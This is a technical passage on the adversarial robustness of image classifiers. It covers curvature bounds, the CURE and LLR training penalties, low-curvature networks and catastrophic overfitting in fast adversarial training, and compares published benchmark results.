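M/‖g‖ − 2νM²/‖g‖³ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ M/|g·u|

The simplified bounds are much less informative. The lower bound reaches zero when 2νM = ‖g‖², which happens at ν = 0.5 in the example, and it falls to −1 at ν = 1. A sharper estimate of the square root would replace the factor 2 with ½ and keep the lower bound positive up to ν = 2. The upper bound doesn't contain ν, so it can't show any effect of curvature.

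The theorem bounds the distance in the quadratic model, which can differ from the network's real distance. For the two-pixel image, the margin is 0.29 and the gradient is parallel to u, so both bounds give 0.141. The true distance is 0.14, while a linear approximation of the loss would give 0.175. But if the logits are ten times as large, both bounds give 0.76 while the true distance is still 0.14, so the "lower bound" is more than five times too high. The loss of a very confident network is almost flat near the image and rises steeply only farther away, so the derivatives at the image barely reflect that rise.

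### What fine-tuning on DeepFool examples changes

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved the theorem to explain what they observed when they fine-tuned trained networks on DeepFool's adversarial examples. They used ResNet-18 networks and fine-tuned them for 20 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Starting from trained networks let them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training.

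They then computed the curvature profile, the sorted list of all 3,072 eigenvalues of H, and averaged it over 100 random test images. They used finite differences, which also capture the bending at a ReLU network's kinks. On the original networks, a few eigenvalues were large and most were close to zero. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the large ones, and the decision boundaries also became flatter in two-dimensional slices of the input space.

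If the loss were exactly linear around an image, a single fast-gradient-sign step would be the best possible ℓ∞ attack, and further steps would gain nothing. The accuracies of the CIFAR-10 network under four attacks, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, come close to this after fine-tuning:

| Attack | Original network | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 38.0% | 61.0% |
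| ℓ∞ DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Twenty steps of PGD fool the original network on almost every image that survives the single step, but they lower the fine-tuned network's accuracy by only 4.1 points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical, because the fine-tuned network is more robust but a simple attack does nearly as well against it as a complex one. All four attacks rely on gradients, so their agreement alone can't rule out gradient masking.

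The earlier ImageNet distances fit the same pattern. DeepFool's median distance was 3.4 times SuperDeepFool's on the standard ResNet-50, but only 1.7 times on the adversarially trained one. The robust MNIST network is an exception, with a ratio of 3.9.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later measured input curvature on CIFAR-10 networks trained with stronger attacks. They trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 for 200 passes on clean images and 60 on SuperDeepFool's perturbations, with an ℓ2 limit of 2.6, and compared it with a standard network and the DDN-trained one. The last column gives the Hessian norm divided by the gradient norm at each image.

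| Training | Mean Hessian norm | Mean normalized curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 600 | 74 |
| DDN perturbations | 2.86 | 4.3 |
| SuperDeepFool perturbations | 0.73 | 1.7 |

Training on SuperDeepFool's perturbations reduced the Hessian norm by a factor of about 820, but the normalized curvature by a factor of only 45. The rest, a factor of roughly 18, must come from smaller gradients. For the DDN-trained network, the same calculation gives a factor of about 12. (These are ratios of averages, so they are rough.)

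The SuperDeepFool-trained network had a quarter of the DDN-trained network's Hessian norm and slightly better clean accuracy, 90.8% against 89.0%. Its median adversarial distance was also larger under four of five attacks. But the two networks had almost the same robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so a fourfold difference in curvature doesn't guarantee a large difference in robustness at a given perturbation size.

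You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, found a similar association in fast adversarial training, which uses single-step attacks to save time. They replaced the usual loss with an upper bound that also penalizes changes in the logits under attack. This raised robustness for most of the methods they tried, in one case from 37.2% to 41.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, was generally lower with the new loss. But penalizing changes in the logits also favors small gradients, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of curvature either.

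### Is linearity the problem or the cure?

These results seem to contradict the 2014 argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue instead that linearity near the data is beneficial.

The older argument is that many small input changes add up to a large change in the output. If a linear function has n weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the right direction changes the output by εmn. With 784 pixels, ε = 0.25 and an average weight of 0.1, the output changes by 19.6. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on images perturbed by ε = 0.25. The classifier's decision boundary has no curvature, so curvature can't be necessary for adversarial examples.

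Rewriting the lower bound of the 2018 theorem shows how both claims can be true:

α ≥ 2M / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + 2νM))

The distance shrinks when either the gradient or the curvature grows. With no curvature, the bound is M/‖g‖, which is small when the gradient is large compared with the margin, as in the logistic regression example. With almost no gradient, the bound is √(2M/ν), which is small when the curvature is large. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the first case, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare functions that have the same gradient but different curvature.

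Lowering only the gradient norm or only the curvature ν therefore has a limited effect. With M = 1 and ν = 0, cutting the gradient norm from 1 to 0.1 raises the bound from 1 to 10. With ν = 1, the same cut raises it only from 0.73 to 1.32.

The two papers still disagree about how linear ordinary networks are. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of their one-step attack as evidence of linear behavior. But on the original ResNet-18, accuracy was 38.0% after one attack step and 0.2% after 20, so that network was far from linear even within a small perturbation limit.

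"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" recommends more nonlinear models, but distances also give this recommendation little support. The paper cites RBF networks, which respond only to inputs near stored examples. One such network mislabeled 55.4% of perturbed MNIST digits. Its average confidence on those errors was only 1.2%, which is useful but doesn't make the labels correct. The paper ends with a call for training methods that produce more locally stable models, and a method that produces small gradients and low curvature would meet it.

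### Lowering curvature but not the gradient

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that the drop in curvature causes the gain in robustness. Their evidence is that CURE, a training penalty on curvature, makes networks nearly as robust as adversarial training does. This evidence would be convincing if the penalty changed only the curvature.

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, tested curvature and gradient size more separately. Their low-curvature networks use smooth activation functions and limit how strongly each layer can amplify its input, with a penalty that keeps the activations close to linear. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, and measured accuracy under an ℓ2 PGD attack:

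| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalized curvature | Accuracy at 0.1 | Accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Smooth activations and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 38.0% | 16.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Low-curvature network and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
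| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

The methods in the second and third rows cut the Hessian norm by more than 80% but left the gradient norm about the same, and their accuracy at 0.1 rose by at most about two points. Every method that more than halved the gradient norm raised that accuracy by more than 23 points. CURE is one of these methods, so its success doesn't show that low curvature is what makes a network robust.

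Curvature seems to matter once the gradient is small. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 2.3 points at a perturbation size of 0.1 and by 4.6 points at 0.2. The larger gain at 0.2 is consistent with a quadratic term, which grows with the square of the distance.

The quadratic theory had predicted a larger effect from curvature alone. With the average gradient and Hessian norms from the table and a margin of log 2, the lower bound is 0.012 for the standard network and 0.021 for the low-curvature one, an increase of about 70%. But the standard network classified 60% of images correctly under attacks of size 0.05, compared with 77% without an attack, so most of its distances were at least four times the bound. The Hessian at a single point probably overstates how much the loss curves over the length of an attack.

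The comparison may also understate the benefit of low curvature. PGD follows gradients, which change more from point to point on the standard network than on the low-curvature one, so it is more likely to miss adversarial examples there. A stronger attack might lower the standard network's accuracy further and widen the gap.

The gradient penalty isn't a clean test either, because it also reduced the normalized curvature to a third of its original value. Srinivas and colleagues attribute part of this reduction to the term in the loss Hessian that contains the gradient twice. Cutting the gradient norm by a factor of 2.2 would shrink that term by a factor of about 4.9, and the Hessian norm fell by a factor of 7.8.

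On ImageNet, a gradient penalty alone provides most of the robustness that adversarial training does. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a Swin Transformer with a penalty on the gradient's ℓ1 norm at unperturbed images. Under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, its accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training.

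The penalty worked only with smooth activation functions. On ResNet-50, it gave a robust accuracy of 30.0% with GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, but only 6.8% with the ReLU. Adversarial training gave about 32% with either. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the penalty's poor result with the ReLU to optimization, because the penalty's own gradient is unreliable when the network has kinks. Another possible reason is that a small gradient at the image does little to guarantee robustness if the gradient can change abruptly a short distance away.

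*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) replaces curvature in the distance bound with the error of the linear approximation, because that error is defined even at kinks, where the Hessian doesn't exist.

Making a network as linear as possible doesn't make it as robust as possible, because it also has to classify well. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply the activation function bends and trained each network adversarially. Robust accuracy peaked when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and fell outside that range. On CIFAR-10, the best setting reached 54.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 51.4% for the ReLU. They explain the peak partly by the Hessian of the loss with respect to the network's weights. The 2018 bounds use the Hessian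 with respect to the input, so this result doesn't give a best value for input curvature.

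## Penalizing curvature during training

CURE, short for curvature regularization, trains a network to keep the gradient of its loss nearly constant around each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed it in 2018 to test their claim that adversarial training works by lowering loss curvature. If they were right, lowering curvature directly should also make a network robust, without adversarial examples in the training data.

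### From eigenvalues to two gradients

The derivation starts from the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d of the loss Hessian H at a training image. Squaring them makes large eigenvalues of either sign costly, so the ideal penalty is

λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d² = trace(H²)

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a CIFAR-10 image, H has more than nine million entries, far too many to compute at every training step. A random vector z gets around this. If its entries are independent standard normal variables, zᵢzⱼ averages 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so

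average of ‖Hz‖² = average of zᵀH²z = trace(H²)

A finite difference, as before, gives Hz from only two gradients:

Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h

for a small step h. But every additional random vector costs another gradient, and most of them are nearly wasted. Only a few eigenvalues are large, and a random unit vector captures on average 1/3,072 of the sum. The gradient is a much better direction. Its cosine with the most curved direction averaged 0.43 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so a unit vector along the gradient typically captures about 18% of the largest squared eigenvalue.

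Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore replaced the random vectors with a single direction:

z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖₂

They used the sign because they planned to test ℓ∞ perturbations, though the gradient itself gave almost identical results. The final penalty is

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

and training minimizes the usual loss plus γ times this penalty. The factor 1/h² is absorbed into γ.

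Fine-tuning started from trained networks and ran for 20 passes through the data, with γ = 4 for ResNet-18 and γ = 8 for Wide ResNet-28-10. The step h grew from 0 to 1.5 over the first five passes and then stayed there. Since γ was fixed and the penalty is roughly h²‖Hz‖², increasing h also phased in the penalty.

The CURE paper's stated pixel scale of 0 to 255 is puzzling. The gradient's sign vector for a CIFAR-10 image has length 55.4, so a step of h = 1.5 in that direction changes each pixel value by only 0.027, about 300 times less than the perturbations in the paper's tests. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, the same step would change each value by 6.9/255, close to the tested limit of 8/255. That would better fit the goal of measuring how the gradient changes over the neighborhood an attack can reach. It would be worth trying both scales when reimplementing CURE.

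CURE also penalizes large gradients indirectly, through the term p(1 − p)∇F∇Fᵀ in the loss Hessian. This part of the penalty can shrink without the network becoming more robust. For example, halving both logits of the two-pixel image lowers the largest eigenvalue from 5.5 to 1.5 without moving the decision boundary. The usual loss discourages this because smaller logits give the correct class a lower probability.

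### The 2018 results

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The adversarial training figures come from earlier work.

| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, under PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, clean images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
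| Wide ResNet-28-10, under PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

"Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa" describes CURE's robustness as comparable to that of adversarial training. That is generous for ResNet-18, where CURE trails by 7.4 points, but raising accuracy under attack from zero to 36.3% in 20 passes is still a large effect. On SVHN, with perturbations limited to 12/255, accuracy under attack was 0.9% with ordinary training, 28.4% with CURE and 33% with adversarial training. The paper suggests that the remaining gap comes from effects beyond second order or from poorly chosen values of γ and h.

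Penalizing one direction per image also lowered the curvature in others. During fine-tuning, the estimated sum of squared eigenvalues fell steadily while accuracy under attack rose. This estimate was averaged over 1,000 images, with 100 random vectors for each. The final curvature profile was very similar to that of a network fine-tuned on adversarial examples.

A penalty on gradients could easily produce gradient masking, so the Wide ResNet was tested in two further ways. Running PGD for longer, with 40 or 100 steps, lowered accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. Accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients from the network and instead estimates slopes from loss values at random nearby points. If the gradients had been misleading, SPSA should have done better than PGD, but it did slightly worse.

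### What later attacks found

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, tested CURE as a baseline for their own training penalty. Under their strongest attack, which targeted each wrong class in turn, the published CURE model had an accuracy of 37.57%. Their own version of CURE, trained with softplus (a smooth approximation of the ReLU) and a different learning-rate schedule, reached 45.43%. They attribute the gains of their reimplementations mainly to the schedule.

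Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on two published CURE models in 2020. The accuracy of one fell from the reported 41.4% to 38.50%, and that of the other from 36.3% to 33.70%. Adversarial training lost a similar amount, so its lead over CURE remained:

| Evaluation | CURE | Adversarial training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, Wide ResNet-28-10 | 41.4% | 45.8% | 4.4 |
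| Qin and colleagues, published models | 37.57% | 44.54% | 7.0 |
| Qin and colleagues, own Wide ResNet-28-8 | 45.43% | 48.79% | 3.4 |
| Qin and colleagues, own Wide ResNet-40-8 | 45.51% | 49.79% | 4.3 |
| Croce and Hein, published models | 38.50% | 44.04% | 5.5 |

The third and fourth rows are the fairest comparison, because the same team trained both networks with the same activation function and architecture.

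CURE's original evaluation has held up well. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy by more than 10 points for 13 of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, but by less than 3 points for both CURE models. Square Attack, the only one of AutoAttack's four attacks that uses no gradients, was the weakest on the CURE models, which is the opposite of what severe gradient masking would produce.

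Qin and colleagues found that their softplus CURE model kept 58.7% accuracy against DeepFool, about 13 points more than against their strongest attack, so testing with DeepFool alone would have made the model look much more robust than it was.

### The leading defenses in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defenses, ranks CURE 87th of 98 CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The leaderboard lists the network as a ResNet-18, but its clean accuracy of 83.11% matches the Wide ResNet in the CURE paper. The top-ranked model, a Wide ResNet-94-16 from Bartoldson and colleagues, classifies 73.71% of images correctly under AutoAttack and 93.68% without an attack. Its training data included 300 million synthetic images.

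Much of the 35-point difference comes from data and scale. The best model on the list trained without extra or synthetic images reaches 58.09%, which is still almost 20 points above CURE. A ResNet-18 trained on the same limited data reaches 52.48%, although it is much smaller than the Wide ResNet that CURE used.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a different leader, Bartoldson and colleagues' network with an added operation called MeanSparse, at 75.28% accuracy. MeanSparse interferes with gradients, and an attack that replaces its gradient with a usable approximation has since lowered the accuracy to 73.10%, which puts the model second on RobustBench. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network first.

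All 98 models date from 2018 to 2024, according to Bunzel, so the leaderboard may be missing better recent defenses. He also reports that the ten most robust models average 93.65% accuracy on unperturbed images, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%, a difference of about 6 errors per 100 images.

### Low-curvature networks

CURE lowers curvature at the training images, but the reduction may not carry over fully to new images. Srinivas and colleagues found that the gradient and Hessian norms of an ordinary network were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images. Their low-curvature networks instead limit curvature everywhere through the design of the layers.

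They measure normalized curvature, the size of the Hessian relative to the gradient:

C(x) = ‖H‖₂ / (‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂ + a small constant)

Here ‖H‖₂ is the largest absolute eigenvalue, and the constant prevents division by zero. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies the Hessian norm by 10 but leaves C practically unchanged. Normalized curvature also differed much less between training and test images, by only 2.5% for the ordinary network. C still depends on the scale of the logits. For the two-pixel image, halving both logits lowers C from 3.3 to 1.5.

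C has units of inverse length. For a small perturbation r, the gradient changes by at most about C‖r‖ times its own norm. The ordinary CIFAR-100 network had an average C of 271, so its gradient could change by as much as its own norm within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.004. The low-curvature network with a gradient penalty had a C of 25, which increases that distance to about 0.04.

A bound on C for the whole network follows from the chain rule:

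C ≤ sum over layers i of nᵢ · Cᵢ · (s₁ · s₂ · … · sᵢ₋₁)

where nᵢ is the width of layer i, Cᵢ is its largest normalized curvature, and each s is the steepest slope of an earlier layer. Linear layers have no curvature of their own, but a steep one magnifies the curvature of every layer after it. Srinivas and colleagues therefore limit the bending of the activation functions and the slopes of the linear layers.

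For the activation, they use a centered softplus:

s₀(x) = (1/β) · log((1 + e^(βx)) / 2)

The centered softplus, log((1 + exp(βx))/2)/β, has a normalized curvature of at most β. It is practically a ReLU when β is very large, and it approaches the line x/2 as β approaches zero. Ordinary softplus lacks the division by 2, so its value at zero is (log 2)/β, which grows without limit as β shrinks.

To limit the slopes, they divide the weights of each convolutional and fully connected layer by the layer's steepest slope, which makes the new maximum exactly 1. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, gets an adjustable upper limit γ on its slope. (This γ is unrelated to CURE's.) Training then adds the penalty

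λ₁ · (sum of all β) + λ₂ · (sum of all log γ)

The penalty takes very little compute because it involves only a few parameters per layer and no gradients with respect to images. It does not minimize the bound itself, because multiplying all the slopes together made the bound grow extremely large in deep networks.

Not every part of the design was necessary. Normalized curvature was 70 with the full design, 57 with the centered softplus alone, and 66 with the limit on batch normalization alone. With only the convolutions normalized, it was 359, higher than in the ordinary network. Clean accuracy was about 77% in every case. Normalizing the convolutions also took the most computation, so a practical version could probably leave it out.

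The earlier PGD results showed that low curvature by itself added little robustness. A weak attack could have hidden a larger benefit, but results from a stronger attack, a targeted version of APGD, make this less likely. Under this attack, the ordinary network kept 22.1% accuracy and the low-curvature network 23.7%. Adding a gradient penalty to the low-curvature design raised accuracy to 52.5%, compared with 55.2% for adversarial training.

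### Certificates from a curvature bound

A curvature bound that holds everywhere can prove that no adversarial example exists within some distance. Let F be the lead of the wrong class over the correct one, and suppose no eigenvalue of its Hessian exceeds K > 0 at any input. The argument behind the 2018 lower bound then applies to F itself, so no perturbation can change the label if its ℓ2 length is below

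(‖∇F‖/K) · (√(1 + 2K|F(x)|/‖∇F‖²) − 1)

The 2018 theorem used the curvature at one point and assumed a quadratic loss, whereas a valid K turns the estimate into a proof.

On the ellipse, K is 8. From (1, 0.5), the certified radius is 0.342 and the true distance to the boundary is 0.350. The certificate also works near the center, where DeepFool's step was about twenty times too long. From (0.1, 0), the certified radius is 0.974 and the true distance is 0.998.

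These results are this good because K is exact. If the best available bound were 1,000 times too high, the certified radius at (1, 0.5) would fall to 0.022. In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi (2020) bound the Hessian recursively, layer by layer, much as Srinivas and colleagues do for normalized curvature. Such bounds multiply worst cases that may never occur together, so they tend to become loose in deep, wide networks. A ReLU network has no finite K because it has kinks.

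### Curvature penalties in dataset distillation

Dataset distillation replaces a large training set with a few synthetic images per class, so that networks can train on them quickly. *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces GUARD, a method meant to make networks trained on such images robust without further effort. GUARD adds a CURE-style penalty to the network that an existing method, SRe²L, uses to generate the synthetic images.

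On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, GUARD raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 5.0% to 19.7% and clean accuracy from 42.4% to 57.9% with ten synthetic images per class. Using an adversarially trained network instead gave a clean accuracy of 12.8%, barely above chance. On full ImageNet with 50 images per class, GUARD raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.5% to 7.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 46.8% to 39.9%.

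Xue and colleagues' results contradict their claim that GUARD is consistently more robust than MTT, another distillation method. With ten images per class on ImageNette, MTT kept 33.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. The perturbation limit was only 1/255, an eighth of the customary CIFAR-10 limit. Some entries also look like errors. One CIFAR-10 network has 31.0% accuracy on clean images and 46.9% under PGD, although an attack should not make a classifier more accurate. GUARD probably improves on SRe²L, since the gains appear across several datasets, but these numbers are too unreliable to measure by how much.

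### Replacement or approximation

At the usual perturbation sizes, a curvature penalty only approximates adversarial training. CURE controls only how much the gradient changes over one step in one direction, so the loss can still rise steeply elsewhere within the perturbation limit. Adversarial training did better in every one of Qin and colleagues' matched comparisons, by a modest 3.4 to 4.3 points.

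In 2018, the computation CURE saved was a good reason to accept this gap. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted two backward passes for its penalty, compared with about ten for a strong attack, and CURE needed only 20 passes through the data when starting from a trained network. Single-step adversarial training also took little computation, but at the time it did not produce robust networks.

The saving per training pass is smaller than this count suggests, because updating the weights requires differentiating through the gradients in the penalty. Srinivas and colleagues measured about 500 seconds per pass through the data for CURE, the same as for adversarial training with a three-step attack. Ordinary training took 100 seconds, and their low-curvature design took 160. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which studies the stability of explanations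 for a network's predictions, found that explicit curvature-related penalties made training about four times slower. It recommends influencing the curvature indirectly, through the dynamics of ordinary training.

Fast adversarial training has since improved too. RobustBench lists two such methods at 43.2% and 43.9% robust accuracy, both on networks smaller than CURE's. A single-step method from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reached 42.4% under AutoAttack on a Wide ResNet-28-10. All three beat the published CURE models, so there is now little reason to choose CURE only to save compute.

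For very small perturbations, penalties can match or outperform adversarial training. In the APGD test by Srinivas and colleagues, CURE combined with a gradient penalty kept 60.8% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for adversarial training, though its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. The adversarial training in that comparison was fairly weak, with three attack steps and an ℓ2 limit of 0.1. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows perturbations about 17 times as long, and over that distance the gradient and curvature at the image predict the loss much less accurately.

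## Penalizing departures from local linearity

The curvature at an image describes the loss only near that image, while an attack can change the image as much as the perturbation limit allows. In 2019, Qin and colleagues introduced the local linearity regularizer (LLR), which penalizes the largest error of the linear approximation within that limit.

### The local linearity error

For a perturbation δ, the gradient at x predicts that the loss will change by δ·∇ℓ(x). The error of this prediction is

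g(δ) = |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

The local linearity error γ(ε, x) is the largest value of g(δ) over all perturbations with an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε. (It has nothing to do with the weight γ in CURE.) Adding and subtracting the linear prediction gives a bound on the change in loss:

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| = |δ·∇ℓ(x) + [ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)]|

≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + g(δ) ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x)

For the two-pixel image and ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation is (−0.1, −0.1), which moves the image onto the decision boundary. The loss rises by 0.290. The gradient term accounts for 0.232 of this and the remaining 0.058 is γ, so the bound is exact here.

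If the loss is quadratic, g(δ) is half the absolute value of δᵀHδ, so penalizing γ penalizes curvature. For other losses, γ and the curvature at the image can change in opposite directions. Multiplying both logits of the two-pixel image by 10 lowers the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian from 5.5 to 2.3 but raises γ from 0.058 to 0.686. γ increases because the confident classifier's loss rises steeply farther from the image, which the Hessian at the image doesn't capture. γ is also defined at the kinks of a ReLU network, where the Hessian is not.

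### The LLR objective and its inner search

LLR adds both terms of the bound to the ordinary loss:

ℓ(x) + λ γ(ε, x) + μ |δ*·∇ℓ(x)|

Here δ* is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is least accurate. The last term penalizes the slope because a perfectly linear loss can still be steep, like that of the logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues fooled on 99% of images. This term measures the slope only along δ*, and the loss may be steeper in other directions, so the objective is not quite the same as the bound.

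Finding δ* requires an inner search, as in adversarial training. The search starts from a random perturbation because g has its minimum value of zero at δ = 0, where its gradient gives no direction. It then proceeds like PGD, but increases g instead of the loss.

A weak inner search ruins adversarial training because a network can lower its training loss simply by bending the loss surface until the search fails. Under LLR, such bending raises the penalty if the search detects it, and the penalty keeps the surface smooth enough for a short search to work. Qin and colleagues compared the two methods with very short searches on a Wide ResNet-28-8, setting μ to zero. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under their strongest attack at 8/255:

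| Inner steps | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust | LLR, clean | LLR, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.45% | 0.00% | 93.03% | 1.60% |
| 2 | 76.63% | 0.00% | 90.46% | 44.50% |

One step was too few even for LLR, but two were enough for substantial robustness. The best CIFAR-10 models still used 10 or 15 steps, so LLR saved little or no computation there.

The idea for LLR came from measuring γ during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With one or two PGD steps, γ rose to around 10, and the final robust accuracy was zero. With four or more steps, γ stayed around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. Going from four steps to 16 added only 0.23 percentage points of robust accuracy.

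Two-step training doesn't always fail, however. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 with two PGD steps of size ε/2 and reached 48.43% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with 10 restarts. They suspect that the earlier failure came from the learning-rate schedule and from using the Adam optimizer inside the attack. The 48.43% isn't directly comparable with LLR's 44.50% because the attacks were different, but LLR's advantage at two steps is probably much smaller than it appears in the table.

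### What LLR achieved

On a Wide ResNet-40-8 with softplus activations, LLR had the highest accuracy under the strongest attack. TRADES, in the last row, is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between predictions for clean and perturbed images.

| Training (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Clean | 20-step sign attack | Untargeted attack | Every wrong class targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
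| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |

Adversarial training looks slightly better than LLR under the two weaker attacks, but its accuracy drops by 5.5 points under the strongest attack, compared with 2.1 for LLR. The weaker attacks evidently missed more adversarial examples on the adversarially trained network than on the LLR network.

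LLR's result has held up unusually well. When Croce and Hein compared individual attacks on the published network, the lowest accuracy was 52.85%, almost the same as the 52.81% originally reported. (The leading network on RobustBench now reaches 73.71%.) The 65.87% accuracy that Qin and colleagues report for LLR under DeepFool is at least 13 points too high, so DeepFool overestimated robustness here too.

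On ImageNet, LLR's advantage depended on the perturbation size. Feature denoising, the third method in the table, adds layers that filter noise out of the network's internal features.

| Training (ImageNet, ResNet-152) | Inner steps | Clean | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLR, 4/255 | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| Adversarial training, 4/255 | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| Feature denoising, 4/255 | 30 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
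| LLR, 16/255 | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% |
| Adversarial training, 16/255 | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| Feature denoising, 16/255 | 30 | 66.8% | 7.5% |

At 4/255, LLR was more accurate than adversarial training and trained five times faster, taking 7 hours rather than 36 hours on 128 TPU cores. But Qin and colleagues evaluated only 1,000 images and left out their strongest attack, which would have had to target up to 999 wrong classes per image. The 47% figure is therefore probably somewhat too high, and the figures for the other methods may be too.

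At 16/255, LLR had about 13 points lower clean accuracy than adversarial training and was no more robust. Requiring linearity over such a large region is a severe constraint. For a quadratic loss, quadrupling ε makes γ 16 times as large. Qin and colleagues argue that 16/255 is too large for ImageNet, and they show an example in which the attack erased the curb beside a bobsled track.

### Catastrophic overfitting

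Training on examples from the fast gradient sign method takes the least computation of any form of adversarial training, but it often works for a while and then fails abruptly. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under strong attacks collapses, usually within one pass through the data, while accuracy under the one-step attack used in training stays high or even rises.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed one such collapse on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around the 23rd pass, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under the fast gradient sign method jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also tracked the gradient alignment, which is the average of

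cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))

where η is random noise within the perturbation limit. An alignment of 1 means that the gradient has the same direction at both points. During the collapse, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the image said almost nothing about the gradient a short distance away.

A one-dimensional example shows how this makes the attack fail. Suppose the loss is 4s(1 − s) after a fraction s of the full step. The initial slope predicts a rise of 4 over the full step, but the loss returns to zero by the end. The loss peaks at 1 halfway along, but the adversarial example there is never used in training. The network then trains on harmless perturbations, which is close to training on clean images.

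The collapse also occurred in a shallow network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One of the filters had turned into a Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies noise. Most of its outputs were negative, so most of the ReLUs after it were off, but slight noise switched nearly half of them on and changed the gradient completely. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

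An earlier remedy, proposed by Wong, Rice and Kolter, was to start each attack from a random point. In the CIFAR-10 tests, this raised the largest usable ε only from 6/255 to 9/255. The random start also shortens the average perturbation to roughly the length of an ordinary sign step of 7/255. Using that shorter step without the random start gave nearly the same robust accuracy at 8/255 (45.35% against 45.60%, both with early stopping). A shorter step stays closer to where the linear approximation holds, but that can't be the whole explanation, because N-FGSM, a later method that adds stronger noise to the image before the sign step, prevents the collapse with larger perturbations.

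### GradAlign

GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, adds a penalty on misaligned gradients to one-step adversarial training:

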